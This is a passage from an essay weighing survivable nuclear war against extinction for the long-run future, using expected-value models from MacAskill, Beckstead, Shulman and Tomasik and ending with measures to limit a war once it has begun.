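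Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks and had reviewed a draft, agreed with most of this in a comment below the essay. But he pointed out that the size of a problem differs from how much good more work on it can do. Institutions rarely give extinction the priority that its long-run effects would justify, and nuclear winter had almost no scientific literature. Work on the worst cases might therefore achieve more, even if both dangers were equally large.

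Beckstead replied that when he considered the risks one by one, survivable disasters were about as neglected as extinction. He accepted that nuclear winter received little attention compared with other nuclear questions, but said the main way to prevent one is to avoid a war between the United States and Russia, which governments already worked on. He thought Shulman's point applied best to disaster shelters, though his own earlier research had found limited potential in building more of them. Shulman accepted these points. Neglect therefore gives no general reason to put extinction first, though it may favour particular projects.

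### Survival multiplied by flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, offers a more general framework:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F is the value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the best future that people could realistically achieve. For illustration, MacAskill sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. Removing every threat to survival would then add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible, with the same risk of catastrophe, would gain 72%. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would gain the same 2% as removing every threat to survival.

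A nuclear war could lower S by causing permanent collapse, and F by leaving worse institutions or values. If a war left 98% of S and 95% of F, the expected value would fall by about 7%. MacAskill concludes that people concerned with the long-run future should not automatically put extinction first, because survivable catastrophes could do lasting damage to F.

The case is weakest on whether anyone can reliably raise F, and MacAskill calls this doubt the strongest argument against his view. Preventing a war avoids some of the difficulty, because people can avoid wrecking the present society without knowing what an ideal one looks like.

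In a supplement, MacAskill and Philip Trammell argue that the worlds that need saving from catastrophe tend to be the badly run ones. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, and the expected F is only 1.9% rather than 10%. MacAskill and Trammell use this to favour work on flourishing over work on survival. The argument is less useful for comparing the two kinds of nuclear war, because a world that narrowly avoided either one is probably quarrelsome and badly governed.

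### Are futures either wonderful or worthless?

Bostrom's rule would still be right if nearly all possible futures fell into two groups, one close to worthless and the other close to ideal. Then only the chance of ending up in the good group would matter. MacAskill and Assadi call this idea Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

First, any reasonably good civilisation might drift towards the best one. MacAskill and Assadi answer that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care. Second, value might have a ceiling that any decent future comes close to. But there is no obvious limit to how bad things can be, so futures that contain great suffering could still differ enormously in value. Finally, the best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, which would make everything short of the ideal almost worthless by comparison. They are agnostic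 about this, but point out that different groups might divide up the future's resources. If one group put half of them to the best possible use, the future would be about half as good as it could be.

The reply about divided resources is the most persuasive, because it requires no view about what is valuable. It also fits the aftermath of a nuclear war, when a few surviving countries might shape most of what followed.

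An example shows how Bostrom's rule can go wrong. Terrorists have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity with biological weapons this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its lasting authoritarian control would make the future 5% worse at every later time. The change in expected value is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if we do. Suppose that without the world government P_b is 0.99 and K_b is 100, and that with it P_x is 1 and K_x is 95. The government then adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 through greater safety but loses 1 × 5 = 5 through worse rule. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because maxipok considers only P. The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a nuclear war after which humanity is certain to survive but lives under a worse order.

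### The break-even point

Let p₁ be the chance of a nuclear war that humanity survives, p₂ the chance of one that causes extinction, and d the share of long-run value that the survivable war would destroy on average. If extinction destroys all of that value, the two dangers are equal when

p₁ × d = p₂, or d = p₂/p₁

With invented chances of 5% and 0.05%, the break-even point d is 1%. With the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, it would be about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts.

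The value of d depends on what happens after the war. The table gives two sets of invented numbers. A plus sign means the rebuilt civilisation has a better future than the present one would have had.

| What follows the war | Change in long-run value | Chance if recovery is doubtful | Chance if recovery is nearly certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent collapse | −100% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Recovery with worse institutions or values | −10% | 30% | 20% |
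| Recovery with better ones | +10% | 10% | 20% |
| Recovery much as before | 0 | 58% | 59.8% |
| **Average loss, d** | | **4%** | **0.2%** |

In the first case, the survivable war reduces the future's expected value by 5% × 4% = 0.2%, four times the 0.05% reduction from extinction. In the second, it reduces it by only 0.01%, so extinction matters five times as much. Nobody has good enough evidence to rule out either case.

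Even a small chance of permanent collapse has a large effect. If better and worse recoveries cancel out, a 1% chance of never recovering reaches the break-even point. Anyone who thinks recovery is probable but not nearly certain would put the chance higher than that. Shulman has guessed that the risk of permanent failure is "on the lower end" even after a nuclear war that killed the overwhelming majority of humanity, but that could mean a figure above or below 1%.

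The effect of institutions and values is much less stable, because it is the difference between two uncertain quantities. In the second column, moving ten percentage points from worse recoveries to better ones would make d negative, meaning that, by this calculation, the war would improve the future. This would not be a reason to want a war, but it shows that anyone who believes the harm would last needs evidence about values as well as a general fear of disruption.

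MacAskill's low figure for F makes this harder to argue. If the future is likely to be only a tenth as good as it could be, a rebuilt civilisation could do ten times better, while a worse one could lose at most the value the future would otherwise have had (setting aside futures worse than nothing). A 1% chance of doubling the future's value would cancel out a 1% chance of permanent collapse. MacAskill therefore also needs his claim that present institutions are unusually good, so that a fresh start would probably be worse. The research on war and attitudes supports part of that claim, mainly the loss of impartiality.

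Extinction might also destroy only part of the long-run value. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop civilisation if humans alone died out. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, guesses that the chance of another species settling space is only about 10%. If extinction destroyed only half of the long-run value, the break-even point would fall from 1% to 0.5%. But a nuclear winter severe enough to kill every human would also kill many other large animals, so this adjustment should probably be smaller than for a disease that affected only people.

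### Could a war have good effects?

Beckstead considers three ways a catastrophe might improve the future. The survivors might treat it as a warning. It might delay dangerous technology and give people more time to prepare. Or modern civilisation might be doing more harm than good, through inequality, damage to nature or its treatment of animals, in which case an interruption would be welcome.

Beckstead replies that people learn narrow lessons from warnings. Campaigners often cite the 1918 flu when they argue for protection against pandemics, but it did not prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. A commenter, Sören Mindermann, suggested that a disaster caused by poor international coordination would teach a broader lesson. Beckstead doubted it, since many devastating wars had involved failures of coordination and had done little to help countries cooperate on climate change. MacAskill adds that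 the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than before Covid, while confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen.

These replies are weakest for nuclear war itself, because even a narrow lesson from such a war would be about nuclear weapons, the danger in question. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow had set up a direct line and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they learned their lesson without a war, and both governments were still in place to negotiate.

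More time is valuable only if people use it well. Beckstead argued that it is hard to prepare for a technology decades ahead because nobody yet knows what work will be needed, whereas competent and humane institutions help whatever happens. Mindermann replied that institutions might also improve during a few extra centuries. Beckstead accepted the point but saw no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than it slowed social progress. A delay helps if social progress continues while technology stalls, but hunger and war could easily set back both.

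Beckstead believes that progress has been good on balance, and that people can correct many of the present order's faults with far less harm than a catastrophe would cause. The second point is a decisive reason not to welcome a war, but it does not settle the size of d, because a war could remove some bad institutions even though reform would have been a much better way to remove them. Someone who thinks industrial civilisation is a moral disaster because of factory farming, for example, will still get a lower d than Beckstead does.

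### Conflict and the race to build AI

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Tomasik argues that the worst long-run effect of a catastrophe might be more conflict among the survivors. Frightened states take bigger risks to develop powerful technology first and trust each other less. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed over 130,000 people during the Second World War. India developed nuclear weapons after its conflict with China, and Pakistan after its defeat by India in 1971.

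Tomasik fears a similar race to build AGI. Cautious states might cooperate to build a system that respected many people's values, whereas rivals might use the first one that worked. He guesses a future shaped by such a race could be 10% to 1,000% worse than a slow and cooperative one. He also thinks conflict would push survivors to regain technology but not towards democracy, which makes a technically advanced dictatorship a real possibility.

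His argument applies best to wars that leave some large powers intact, because a country with no electricity cannot race to build anything. If India and Pakistan destroyed each other's cities, the United States and China would still have their laboratories, and they would have a new reason to fear each other. A relatively small nuclear war might therefore do more long-run damage than we would expect from its death toll. Tomasik notes that a common enemy can instead bring hostile groups together, but he thinks that wars more often lead to further wars.

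In July 2015, Tomasik added a note that partly withdrew his conclusion. He had hoped to persuade "negative utilitarians", who care only about reducing suffering, that preventing catastrophes was in their interest. He then came to think that some catastrophes, such as an attack with engineered diseases, had a significant chance of killing everyone. Negative utilitarians could see extinction as an advantage, since it would prevent humans from spreading suffering through space. Tomasik therefore stopped supporting efforts to reduce existential risks other than those from AGI. The note does not change his account of conflict and arms races. He insists that nobody should ever support a catastrophe, because so many people care deeply about preventing one.

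### Unpredictable effects and future people

All these calculations depend on a war's effects lasting for an extremely long time. Many past upheavals mattered less and less as the centuries passed. If all effects short of extinction faded like this, worse institutions would do almost no harm to the long-run future. MacAskill and Assadi reply that permanent lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They describe how a temporary advantage could become permanent. A dictator might secure power for 10 years, use them to secure another 20, and acquire AGI within that time. Or different groups might settle different star systems and keep them indefinitely, because attacking across such distances would be very hard. Both routes involve technology that nobody has yet built, so they show how effects could persist, but not that the effects of a nuclear war would.

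Other critics accept that the effects could last but doubt that anyone can predict whether they would be good or bad. A harsh postwar regime might provoke a liberal revolution 300 years later, and a generous one might collapse. If we have no idea which is more likely, the second and third rows of the table cancel out, and d equals the chance of permanent collapse. d is the same if the effects of institutions fade. Either objection would remove most of the argument about values but leave the argument about recovery, which may be enough on its own.

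Humanity might also face so many later dangers that its expected future is fairly short. In a model published by the Uehiro Oxford Institute, cutting this century's existential risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk in each century. If r is 20%, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only five centuries.

Such pessimism makes extinction less important, but it makes a survivable war look worse by comparison. If, for illustration, the whole expected future were worth 20 centuries like this one, a war that ruined half of the present century would destroy 2.5% of the total, even if civilisation then recovered completely. That immediate damage alone would exceed the 1% break-even point. If the future instead lasted Parfit's billion years, the same damage would be negligible.

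Some people do not think it is a loss if future people never exist. On that view, a war that kills 99% of humanity is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone, and the more likely of the two is clearly the greater concern. Someone who holds this view might still care whether the people who do exist later live under a tyrant, but that concern faces what Parfit calls the Non-Identity Problem. A nuclear war would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. A descendant living under a cruel postwar regime could not say that the war had made her worse off. Parfit answers that we need a principle about how good people's lives are, whoever those people turn out to be, though he admits he did not find a fully satisfactory one.

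Ethics that ignores later generations seems too narrow for this subject. During the Cold War, people often asked whether it was better to be "red or dead" (to live under communism or die in a nuclear war). McMahan (1986) objected that this question leaves out the effects of a nuclear war on future generations.

### The case from present lives

Governments do not have to settle any of this before they act. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the interests of people alive today justify far more spending on prevention. They object to basing policy on the long-run future because many voters reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, and because such a policy would demand too much. It could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk.

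They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. Their proposed programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. This would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. A strict discount for delay lowers it to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive.

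The reduction of 0.1 points is a judgement, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about which nuclear policies work. But the nuclear measures would probably cost no more than $10 billion, a small part of the total. They include taking American land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. By the same method, these measures would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000 over the decade. If a nuclear war would kill one billion people rather than five billion, they would still need to lower it by less than 1 in 10,000.

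If only present lives count, extinction is about 1.6 times as bad as a war that kills five billion people. Such a war is many times as likely as extinction, so on this view it matters far more. People who disagree about the long-run future can therefore agree that preventing such a war deserves a large effort.

### Limiting a war once it has begun

Preventing nuclear war reduces the risk of both extinction and a catastrophe that humanity survives, so the distinction matters most for how governments prepare in case prevention fails. If only extinction mattered, the best preparation might be a few remote refuges with enough people and supplies to continue the species. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund refuges when voters are willing to pay for them. But a refuge for 5,000 people would do little to help a billion survivors elsewhere grow food, run courts or hold elections. Tomasik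 notes that shelters do nothing to prevent the disorder after a catastrophe, and that recovery plans might make catastrophes more likely by making them seem less frightening.

*Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl, 2023), a guide for donors from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, emphasises that larger nuclear wars may be disproportionately worse than smaller ones, both for people alive now and for the long-run future. The invented figures below split the 5% chance of a survivable war between a smaller war and a larger one.

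| War | Chance | Long-run value lost if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.0225% |
| Very large but survivable | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Extinction | 0.05% | 100% | 0.05% |

Very large wars make up only a tenth of the probability of survivable war in the table, but over two-thirds of the expected loss from it. Preventing a tenth of all the wars in the table would reduce the total loss by 10%, while keeping a tenth of the two larger kinds limited would reduce it by about 8%. For the long-run future, stopping a war early could therefore be nearly as good as preventing it, although only prevention would spare the people under the first bombs. This result would be weaker if Tomasik is right that even a limited war could set off a dangerous arms race.

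Ruhl argues that donors have neglected work on what happens after the first explosion, which the military calls "right of boom". In a review of the guide, James Scouras, a former chief scientist of a US defence office, complains that American and allied governments have relied on deterrence alone. He wants more research on preventing small nuclear wars from growing and on recovering from nuclear wars of every size. One possible reason Ruhl gives for the neglect is that funders believe such work is dangerous. The worry is reasonable, since leaders who expected to keep a war limited might be more willing to start one. Ruhl also stresses that experts' theories about nuclear war are mostly untested and often untestable, so nobody can say how large this effect would be.

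Some measures still seem useful. Two governments can agree to stop fighting only if they can reach each other and their own forces, so communications that survive the first strikes could save more lives than additional bunkers. The choice of targets matters for the same reason. Killing an enemy's leaders early in a war might disrupt its next attack, but it could also remove the only people with the authority to order its submarines to stop firing, along with the government that the survivors would need.
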